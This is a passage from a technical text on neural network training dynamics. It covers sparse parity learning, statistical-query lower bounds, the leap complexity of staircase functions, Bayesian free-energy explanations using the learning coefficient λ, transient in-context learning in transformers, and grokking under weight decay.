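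An architecture that multiplies k weighted sums shows why the improvement comes so late. Each sum covers its own block of inputs, one of which is relevant. Suppose all weights start at 1 and the loss is again minus the label times the output. The average gradient is then zero for the irrelevant weights, and all relevant weights share a value a that obeys

da/dt = a^(k − 1)

This is also how a deep linear network with k layers grows at first. For k = 4 the solution is a = 1/√(1 − 2t), which becomes infinite at t = 0.5. If each block has 400 inputs, the irrelevant ones add noise of typical size 20 to each sum, giving these accuracies:

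| Share of the time to t = 0.5 | Relevant weight a | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50.0% |
| 75% | 2 | 50.0% |
| 99% | 10 | about 51% |
| 99.99% | 100 | almost 100% |

Barak and colleagues proved that for k ≥ 3, the share of time gradient flow spends at 49% error or more approaches one as the blocks grow.

### The statistical-query bound

A lower bound from learning theory explains why better gradient methods may not help much. A statistical query returns the average of some function of the input and the label, with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Average gradients are lists of such answers. *Computational Complexity in Property Testing* (2025) explains that if the input distribution is known, we only need to consider queries about correlations, E[g(x)y] with g between −1 and 1, because two of them can replace any other query.

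The argument has two steps:

1. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of their correlations with any g add up to at most one. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation larger than τ. For τ = 0.1, that is 100 parities.
2. Suppose the answer is zero whenever the tolerance allows it. Each such answer then eliminates at most 100 of the 249,900 candidates, so the learner needs about 2,500 queries.

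*Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) gives a general lower bound of (Dτ² − 1)/2 on the number of queries a learner needs, where τ is the error allowed in each answer. D is the statistical-query dimension, the largest number of functions in the class whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/D. For k-sparse parities, D is at least the number of ways to choose k of the d inputs, which grows like d^k. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) reaches the lower bound with a form of stochastic gradient descent that uses only the signs of the gradients.

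Extra width can make up for imprecise gradients. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, measure a network's effective width by the number of independent directions needed to approximate the outputs of its hidden units. A unit that depends on only a few inputs gets a stronger signal if those inputs include the right ones, but the network then needs more units to cover all combinations. For an idealized learner with non-negative weights, effective width times the number of samples has to be about d^(k − 1), up to logarithmic factors. Once the network has found the right inputs, about k units are enough. In experiments with three-bit parities, the width summed over training steps grew roughly like d², as predicted, but d was at most 11.

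### Ways around the bound

The bound limits running time, not the number of samples, as *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) points out. It also applies only to algorithms that use averages. Without label noise, each sample gives a linear equation modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination can find the relevant inputs in polynomial time from little more than d samples. A few wrong labels make this method fail. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* describes a class of parities that an algorithm can learn efficiently from noisy labels, though no statistical-query algorithm can. For sparse parities with noisy labels, researchers generally believe that the running time must grow like a power of d that increases with k.

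Stochastic gradient descent isn't strictly a statistical-query algorithm either, because it computes gradients from individual samples. Singh and colleagues call it an open question whether it can take advantage of this.

Training repeatedly on the same samples can also help. After one step on a sample, the weights depend on its label, so a second step can respond to a nonlinear function of the label, such as y². *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (2024) shows that reuse can overcome limits that apply when every sample is fresh. For a parity, y² is always 1, so this mechanism adds no information. But Barak and colleagues trained networks on parities with far fewer than d^k samples by reusing them with weight decay. The networks often memorized the training set long before they learned the rule. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) studies this delay for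 a parity of three bits out of 40, with 1,000 training samples.

Supervising intermediate steps can make parities much easier to learn. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, proved that gradient training with finite precision needs many iterations to learn a parity from its final label alone. If the loss also includes intermediate parities, and the network receives the correct result of each earlier step, a one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single gradient update. For example, it can learn x₁x₂x₃x₄ by learning x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ separately and then multiplying them. Each step involves only two factors, so the network doesn't have to find all four inputs at once.

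### Staircases and the leap

Some target functions provide such intermediate steps by themselves. In the staircase

y = x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

the first term correlates strongly with a single input, so the network can learn x₁ quickly. This makes x₂ easier to find. For the same ReLU unit as before, the second term contributes E[x₁x₂·x₂·h(x)] = E[x₁h(x)] to the pull on the second weight. At the start, with d = 51, this is about 0.06. Once the weight on x₁ is large enough to decide when the unit is active, it rises to 0.5. A unit that is active mainly when x₁ and x₂ are both positive then gets a strong gradient for x₃.

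The staircase is easier to learn than x₁x₂x₃ because each term reveals an input that the network needs for the next. This is true even though the staircase depends on the order of its three inputs and so has six times as many candidates.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, call the relevant measure the leap. To compute it, we write the target as a sum of products of inputs, choose an order for the products, and count how many new inputs each one adds. The largest count depends on the order, and the leap is the smallest value it can take. For x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄, starting with x₁ gives counts of 1 and 3, while starting with the longer product gives 4 and 0, so the leap is 3.

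| Target | Leap | Training steps, up to logarithms | Samples for a fixed kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d | at least of order d³ |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d² | at least of order d³ |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 3 | d² | at least of order d⁴ |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | d³ | at least of order d⁴ |

The third column follows from a conjecture by Abbe and colleagues. A kernel method has fixed features, so it cannot use the shorter terms to help it learn the longer ones, and its difficulty in learning the function depends on the longest product.

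### The conjecture and the theorem

The conjecture applies to fully connected networks of polynomial size whose random starting weights favour no direction. The inputs are independent and are either Gaussian or equally likely to be 1 or −1. The target depends on a fixed number of unknown coordinates, or of unknown directions in the Gaussian case. Training minimizes the squared error with a fresh sample at each step. The conjecture is that the error becomes small if and only if the number of steps is at least of order

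d^max(Leap − 1, 1)

up to logarithmic factors and a polynomial in one over the allowed error. Each step computes a gradient in d dimensions, so the total time is of order d^max(Leap, 2) if width and depth are bounded. The conjecture allows exceptions for special values of the coefficients, which together have probability zero if one draws the coefficients at random.

Abbe and colleagues proved the upper bound in a narrower setting. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is a sum of nested products, each adding at least two new inputs, such as x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅. The network has two layers and a suitable smooth activation. Training adjusts the first layer and then the second, keeps the biases fixed, and projects the first-layer weights to keep them bounded. With high probability, the error falls below any chosen level after about d^(Leap − 1) steps on the first layer and a number of steps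 on the second that does not depend on d.

The theorem therefore doesn't cover parities of ±1 inputs or targets that begin with a single input. For targets with leap 1, *The merged-staircase property* (2022) gives a condition that is necessary and nearly sufficient for learning in a number of steps proportional to d.

The exponent Leap − 1 comes from the same kind of growth as in deep linear networks. In a typical unit, each input's weight starts at about 1/√d, so the relevant weights start small even when the unit as a whole does not. For a single product of k ≥ 3 inputs, these weights grow like da/dt = a^(k − 1), which takes a time of order d^((k − 2)/2). Each step must be only about d^(−k/2) long to limit the noise from single samples. Dividing the time by the step length gives d^(k − 1) steps.

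This is still saddle-to-saddle learning, but the length of a plateau depends on how many new inputs the network has to find together. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 hidden units on a sum of four nested products in d = 100 dimensions. The first product used 1 input, and the next three added 4, 4 and 5 new ones. The network learned the products one after another, in roughly d, d³, d³ and d⁴ steps.

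### Ordering by low-degree correlation

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a more general rule for the order. They consider layers that train one after another from vanishing weights. If z is the representation a layer receives, its weights first grow along the vector E[yz] and along the eigenvectors of the matrix

C = E[y·zzᵀ]

A feature is a weighted sum of the entries of z. For a feature of unit length, the eigenvalue measures how strongly its square correlates with the label. The layer therefore selects features by their correlation with the label at degree one or two.

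For y = x₁x₂, the matrix C has eigenvalues 1 and −1, and two entries equal to 1 that link the two relevant inputs. For a parity of three or more inputs, every entry of C is zero, so the layer finds only noise. For the staircase of three terms, the first layer finds x₁ and x₂ but not x₃. The basic procedure would then discard x₃, because it passes on only the features it has selected. Dandi and colleagues suggest extending the procedure with repeated passes.

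With n samples, a feature emerges when its correlation exceeds the noise in the estimate of C. For y = x₁x₂, the correlation is 1 and the noise is about √(d/n), so the pair emerges at a sample size of order d. This threshold resembles the critical sample size in the Bayesian account, but it doesn't depend on how much the feature improves the fit. Learning x₁x₂x₃ would reduce the loss as much as learning x₁x₂, but x₁x₂x₃ has no signal at degree two.

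In a test on photographs of animals and vehicles, features appeared near the sample sizes the theory predicted. The theory is a simplified model of training, and its derivation covers only the early growth of each layer.

### When the posterior would add the parity first

A target that combines a weak linear term with a strong parity separates the two explanations. Let

y = 0.1x₅ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ + noise

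with 51 inputs and noise of unit variance. The parity reduces the loss by 0.5 and the linear term by only 0.005. But for the ReLU unit above, the linear term pulls on its weight with strength 0.05, over forty times the pull of the parity on each of its weights. Gradient descent would therefore learn the linear term first.

A Bayesian learner that compares short formulas would do the opposite and include the parity first. Suppose it gives equal prior probability to all candidates of the same kind and already knows the coefficients. The parity is worth including once n/2 exceeds log 249,900, at about 25 samples. The linear term is worth including once 0.005n exceeds log 51, at about 790 samples.

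One can reply that complexity should be measured by λ, which depends on the network and not on the length of a formula. Barak and colleagues note that the probability of a randomly initialized network resembling a sparse parity is exponentially small in d. A prior over weights therefore assigns the parity a complexity at least proportional to d, which is much more than k log d when d is large.

A rough calculation shows that this reply weakens the contrast but doesn't remove it. A ReLU network can represent a four-bit parity with four active units, which have about 212 weights and biases. The other units can have biases so negative that they never activate, so small changes to their weights have no effect. This gives λ of at most about 106 for the parity and λ = 0 for the zero solution. The parity therefore has a lower free energy than the zero solution once n/2 exceeds 106 log n. If one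 always-active unit and an output bias represent the linear term, its λ is 26.

| Term | Loss removed | Initial pull on a relevant weight | Samples needed, counting formulas | Samples needed, using λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1x₅ | 0.005 | 0.05 | about 790 | about 57,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 0.5 | 0.001 | about 25 | at most about 1,560 |

The last column ignores the bounded terms of the free energy, which could be large with so many weights. But even if they added 500 to the parity's free energy, its threshold would rise only to about 2,700 samples. The linear term would come first only if its λ were about 1 or less. This disagreement is stronger than the one caused by unequal input variances, because rescaling the inputs cannot give the parity a correlation with any single input.

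The example also violates the stricter version of the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, because the critical sample sizes fall from about 57,000 to 1,560 along the training path.

### Sampling the posterior on a parity

In *A simple mean field model of feature learning*, Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer ReLU networks with 512 hidden units on a parity of four bits out of 35. They used Langevin dynamics to sample from the network's posterior, running it for up to 7.5 million full-batch steps. With 100 training examples, the units showed no clear alignment with the parity. With 1,000, a few aligned strongly. In one trained network, nine of the 512 units did so, and their weights were much larger on the four relevant inputs than on the others.

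Counting candidates would suggest that about 25 samples are enough here too, while d^(k − 1) is about 43,000. The sampled networks needed a number between the two. This fits the idea that learning a parity requires more data under a prior over weights than under a prior over formulas, but much less than training on fresh samples.

The result doesn't directly test the free energy formula, because Göring and colleagues divided the log-likelihood by the number of samples. More data therefore did not lower the temperature. Their sampler also follows gradients, so it could have failed with 100 samples even if the posterior favoured the parity. They did not estimate λ. Estimating it for the parity and for a linear function in the same network would test the rough values above.

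Theoretical results show the same gap between data and computation. *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2024) describes earlier proofs that very wide networks trained with Langevin noise can learn sparse parities from a number of samples that does not depend on the leap. However, those methods needed computation exponential in d to reach the best possible sample complexity.

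## Structures that form and later dissolve

A network can lose a structure during training even though the training data stay the same and the loss keeps falling. Both the gradient-flow and Bayesian explanations allow this, because neither requires learning to only add new pieces to old ones. Under gradient flow, a coefficient of a diagonal network can return to zero, and an active unit can become dormant again. In the Bayesian account, the posterior can move to a solution that has nothing in common with the previous one.

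A structure can disappear because the network learns a solution that fits better, or a simpler one that fits equally well. It can also be a temporary structure that helps to form the one that replaces it. The two explanations lead to different predictions in these cases.

### Ridge regression and a list of known tasks

The clearest example is a transformer that learns regression from examples in its input. Each sequence contains 16 pairs (x, y), where x is a list of eight random numbers and y is t·x plus noise with variance 0.125. The vector t, called the task, stays the same throughout a sequence, and the network must predict each y from its x and the earlier pairs. During training, every t comes from a fixed list of M random tasks.

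There are two good ways to make these predictions. Ridge regression estimates t by least squares with a penalty on large values. If X holds the earlier inputs, Y the earlier outputs and σ² is the noise variance, the estimate is

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹XᵀY

This works for new tasks as well as for the M training tasks. The specialized predictor instead averages the training tasks, weighting each by exp(−e/(2σ²)), where e is the task's total squared error on the earlier pairs. It does as well as any predictor can on the training tasks but poorly on new ones.

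For example, suppose tasks are single numbers and the training list contains only 1 and −1. After one pair with x = 1 and y = 0.8, ridge regression estimates the task t as 0.71, while the specialized predictor's estimate is almost exactly 1. The specialized predictor is right if the task came from the training list, but ridge regression is much closer if the task is a new one with t = 0.7.

### A better fit replaces a simpler rule

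In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on this problem. Each run lasted 150,000 steps, with 1,024 new sequences per step. All runs started from the same weights. M ranged from 1 to 32,768, and one further run drew a new task for every sequence.

With very few tasks, the networks went straight to the specialized predictor. With 16 to 128 tasks, their loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose again as they specialized. With 362 or more, they approached ridge regression and stayed there. The turning point came later as the list grew:

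| Tasks in the list | Step with the lowest loss on new tasks | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | specialized |
| 16 | 2,570 | specialized |
| 64 | 9,200 | specialized |
| 128 | 14,700 | specialized |
| 256 | 29,700 | in between |

Carroll and colleagues explain this by a trade-off between loss and complexity (λ) that shifts during training. With a short list, the specialized predictor has both a lower loss and a lower λ, so ridge regression never has the lower free energy. With a longer list, the specialized predictor still fits better, but its λ is higher because the network must store more tasks. The network should then learn ridge regression first and later replace it with the specialized predictor. As M grows, the gap in loss shrinks and the gap in λ widens, which delays the switch.

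The measurements of λ partly support this. Among networks that ended up specialized, λ rose with the number of tasks M, and it passed the value for ridge regression at around the M where the temporary ridge stage appeared. But it levelled off above 32 tasks, possibly because those networks only approximated the specialized predictor. The value for ridge regression comes from networks trained on very many tasks, for which ridge is nearly optimal. With few tasks, a network using ridge regression can still improve, so it need not be at a minimum of the loss, and its λ may not be well defined.

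Saddle-to-saddle theory suggests the same order. Every sequence helps the network learn ridge regression, but only one sequence in M helps it store a particular task. The training signal for specialization should therefore weaken as the list of tasks grows, and the network should switch later. This argument relies on an analogy with simpler networks, since no theorem covers this transformer. The growing delay fits both explanations.

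The networks that never leave ridge regression provide a better test. The specialized predictor has the lower loss for every finite list, so the posterior must favor it once n is large enough. A rough calculation suggests n was large enough here. Before the first pair, ridge regression predicts zero, while the specialized predictor uses the average of the M tasks. This lowers the squared error of the first prediction by about 8/M, and the average over all 16 predictions by about 1/(2M), or 0.0014 for M = 362.

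If each training sequence counts as one sample and L is the squared error, n reaches 154 million by the end of training. Even this small part of the advantage lowers the first term of the free energy by about 212,000. Ridge regression would still have the lower free energy only if its λ were lower by more than 11,000. But storing 362 tasks takes 2,896 numbers, which would add about 1,450 to λ if each number added ½. By this estimate, the posterior would have switched away from ridge regression well before the end of training, but the network did not.

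Carroll and colleagues do not settle on a reason. The network may be unable to represent the specialized predictor accurately enough for a long list. Consistent with this, smaller networks stopped specializing at slightly shorter lists. Changes late in training may also make the network less able to learn new structures, or training may not follow the posterior closely enough for the prediction to hold.

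### Training steps as discounted evidence

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, estimated from data how training time relates to sample size. They trained transformers on regression, classification and a task of guessing the contents of urns. In each case, they modelled the network's output as a weighted average of a memorizing predictor and a generalizing one. After N training steps, the log odds of the memorizing predictor are

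γN^(1 − α)·ΔL − ΔK

ΔL is the memorizing predictor's advantage in loss, and ΔK is its extra complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing each predictor's code and data and raising the compressed size to a power β. They fitted only α, β and γ to the networks' outputs in each setting. The formula also predicted outputs under conditions they had not used for fitting. For regression, it explained 97% of the variance on average.

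In an ordinary posterior, the first term would grow in proportion to the number of samples. Here it grows more slowly. With α = 0.5, for example, a hundred times as many steps provide only ten times as much evidence. Setting the log odds to zero gives the switching time:

N = (ΔK/(γΔL))^(1/(1 − α))

With α = 0.5, doubling the complexity gap quadruples the wait. The measured waits did grow faster than linearly with the number of tasks. Discounted evidence could also explain why Carroll and colleagues' networks kept performing ridge regression when the list was long.

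The close fit is good evidence for a trade-off of this form, but it doesn't establish that the posterior causes the switch. The discount comes from the observed power laws of neural network training, and α and γ depend on how fast a particular network learns. A posterior has no learning rate, yet gradually lowering the learning rate brought the transformers closer to the formula.

If the memorizing predictor fits better and is more complex, its odds always increase with N, so the formula also allows a switch only from the simpler predictor to the memorizing one. A late move to a simpler solution would need another explanation.

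### In-context learning that fades

Transformers can also lose the ability to learn from labelled examples in their input. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer networks of width 64 to classify handwritten characters. Each sequence contained eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one. Three of the eight showed the same character as the unlabelled one, so the network could copy their label. Each character also kept its label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels instead.

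Researchers tested which strategy the network used by giving the characters new labels that were valid only within one sequence. Accuracy on these sequences rose and then fell during runs of up to 50 million steps, while the training loss kept decreasing. An earlier study with the same setup had stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, so in-context learning had looked permanent.

In-context learning declined more slowly with more characters and in wider networks. Weight decay prevented the decline throughout training, unless the weight decay was too strong. In-context learning still faded when weight decay applied only to the attention layers. Applying it to the image encoder or to the layers between the attention layers reduced the decline, probably because these parts store the memorized labels.

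This effect fits both explanations, because weight decay changes gradient flow and also corresponds to a Gaussian prior. Either the changed flow or the prior could favour in-context learning if it needs smaller weights than memorization does.

### Competing strategies with shared parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) examined the internals of a smaller network during the same kind of transition. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each, and it learned 12,800 character classes from sequences with two labelled images. In-context learning dominated after about 3 million sequences and had largely faded by 20 million.

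The strategy that replaced in-context learning was only partly memorization. The network had learned which label belongs to each character, but it gave the right answer only if that label appeared somewhere in the sequence. The second layer still found the label and copied it to the output, but the first layer's heads now attended to the current item instead of the previous one.

To confirm this, Singh and colleagues paired the second layer as it was at the end of training with the first layer from earlier checkpoints of the same run. The network still switched strategies at the usual time. When they froze the first layer, the network's behaviour stopped changing.

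Shared parts can make a strategy much faster to learn. Suppose a strategy needs three weights whose product should be 1, with loss ½(1 − abc)². If all three start at 0.01, gradient flow takes about 100 units of time to leave the plateau. If b and c are already 1, a is half learned after about 0.7. Singh and colleagues build a model of the competition from such products. With single numbers in place of their vectors, its loss is

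((1 − abc)² + μ)(1 − dbc)² + αa²d²

Here abc is the in-context strategy and dbc the final one, with b and c as shared parts. The constant μ makes the in-context strategy fit slightly worse, and the last term makes a and d compete. In the original model, d has more entries than a and so grows more slowly. With b = c = 1 and μ = α = 0.1, the best value of a for each d is:

| d | Best a | Loss |
|---|---|---|
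| 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.048 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loss falls all along this path while the in-context strategy disappears. The starting point, a = 1 and d = 0, isn't a saddle, because increasing d lowers the loss to first order. A temporary structure therefore doesn't have to be a critical point, as long as its successor develops more slowly.

If μ = 0, the in-context strategy fits perfectly, so the loss does not force the network to abandon it. Singh and colleagues tested this by making one of the labelled images identical to the image the network had to classify. In-context learning persisted in both the small network and 12-layer networks. But when both strategies fit equally well, the main Bayesian reason for the switch also disappears, so this experiment does not separate the two explanations either.

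### Does the temporary part help its successor?

The final strategy did not need in-context learning to develop first. When Singh and colleagues prevented the first layer from attending to the previous item throughout training, in-context learning never appeared, but the final strategy developed almost as usual.

The final strategy helped in-context learning, rather than the other way around. When only in-context learning could solve the task, the network got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly if given a fixed second layer from a network that had already switched to the final strategy. That layer might have kept traces of earlier in-context learning, so the researchers repeated the test with layers from a network that had never been able to use in-context learning. Layers taken after about 10 to 32 million sequences still helped, but earlier and later ones did not.

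These results support the dynamical explanation. In-context learning was the only strategy that fitted the data, so with enough data the posterior would favour it even without the borrowed layer. The layer changed how long training took to find it. The comparison is imperfect because fixing a layer also changes which solutions are available. A cleaner test would remove a temporary structure once and then let the whole network train freely. The posterior for the data would be unchanged, so any delay in forming the structure's successor would have to come from the training dynamics.

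A temporary part can also delay the parts that form after it. In the earlier diagonal network, the third coefficient switched on first and later disappeared. Without it, the other two would have switched on at times 0.91 and 1.00 instead of 1.46 and 1.91.

Larger language models also replace some attention heads during training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) tracked the heads that continue repeated patterns in three models with about a billion parameters. Most of the final heads appeared within about the first 1% of training, but the group active at that point overlapped with the final group by only about a third. Some strong early heads later dropped out. We can't tell from this turnover alone whether they helped the later heads form.

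A behaviour can also disappear while much of the structure behind it remains, as the second layer did here. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a more direct case, in which a model was trained further on data that lacked some rules of an artificial grammar. The model quickly stopped using the deleted rules in its output but could still interpret them in its input. Since the data changed, the loss of the behaviour needs no special mechanism to explain it. But the result is a reason to test a network's internal parts before concluding that a structure has gone.

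### A simpler solution replaces an equally good one

In grokking, a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later predicts new ones correctly. The memorizing and generalizing solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, so the free energy depends mainly on λ. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* calculates λ for two-layer networks with squaring units that learn addition modulo p. Under some technical conditions, each distinct unit adds (3p − 1)/2 to λ, up to a maximum.

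For p = 23, each distinct unit adds 34 to λ, so a solution with 20 distinct units has λ = 680 and one with 50 has λ = 1,700. If both have the same loss, the simpler one has a free energy lower by 1,020 log n, apart from smaller terms. It is therefore preferred at every sample size, and no critical sample size corresponds to the switch seen in training.

The bounded terms can make the posterior switch solutions as the training set size n grows. For example, if the memorizing solution has a λ higher by 1 but an advantage of 5 in the bounded terms, the posterior switches to the simpler solution at n = e⁵, or about 148. But the training set in a grokking experiment has a fixed size, so this cannot explain the delay before the network generalizes. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* therefore uses λ to rank the solutions and the training dynamics to explain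 when the switch happens. In its experiments, changes in λ tracked the start of generalization.

Gradient flow on the loss alone does not explain the switch either. Once the loss is exactly zero, so is the gradient, and the network stops moving. Something else has to move it, such as noise or weight decay. The two-weight network shows how weight decay can cause a long delay. With the loss

½(1 − uv)² + (μ/2)(u² + v²)

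gradient flow gives

d(u² − v²)/dt = −2μ(u² − v²)

Suppose training has reached u = 4 and v = 0.25, which fits the target perfectly. Without the penalty, the weights would stay there. With μ = 0.001, the weights slowly become balanced, and the difference between their squares falls from 15.9 to 0.1 in about 2,500 units of time. Halving μ doubles this time. λ doesn't change in this small example, but in larger networks a similar drift can reduce the number of distinct units.

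*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) describes a reduction in the effective width of two-layer ReLU networks. In an experiment with four training points, the loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, but the units kept shrinking until about epoch 16,000. They then gathered around two directions, long after the network had fitted the data.

Changing the starting weights or the learning rate is a better test than changing the weight decay, which alters what both explanations predict. If either change affects the delay but not the final solution, the posterior may still predict which solution training reaches, but it doesn't predict when.

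### Falling λ without weight decay

λ can also fall in networks trained without weight decay. It declined late in training in all of Carroll and colleagues' runs, whatever the number of tasks. By contrast, Elliott and colleagues found that λ rose at each change of policy in reinforcement learning.

Hoogland and colleagues had seen a similar decline in λ in their regression transformer, where many weights also collapsed. Meanwhile, its predictions stayed about the same for typical tasks but got worse for rare tasks with very large coefficients. The network became simpler as measured by λ but also less general, so a fall in λ isn't always a sign of grokking.

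As with the falling λ in the language model, neither explanation fully accounts for this decline. The decline also makes the evidence on ridge regression harder to interpret. For some of the shorter lists, λ jumped around the time the network began to specialize, as Carroll and colleagues' explanation predicts. For longer lists, the jump was weak or absent, but the network also began to specialize close to the general decline, which could have hidden a jump. If one could prevent the weights from collapsing, one could test whether specialization itself raises λ.
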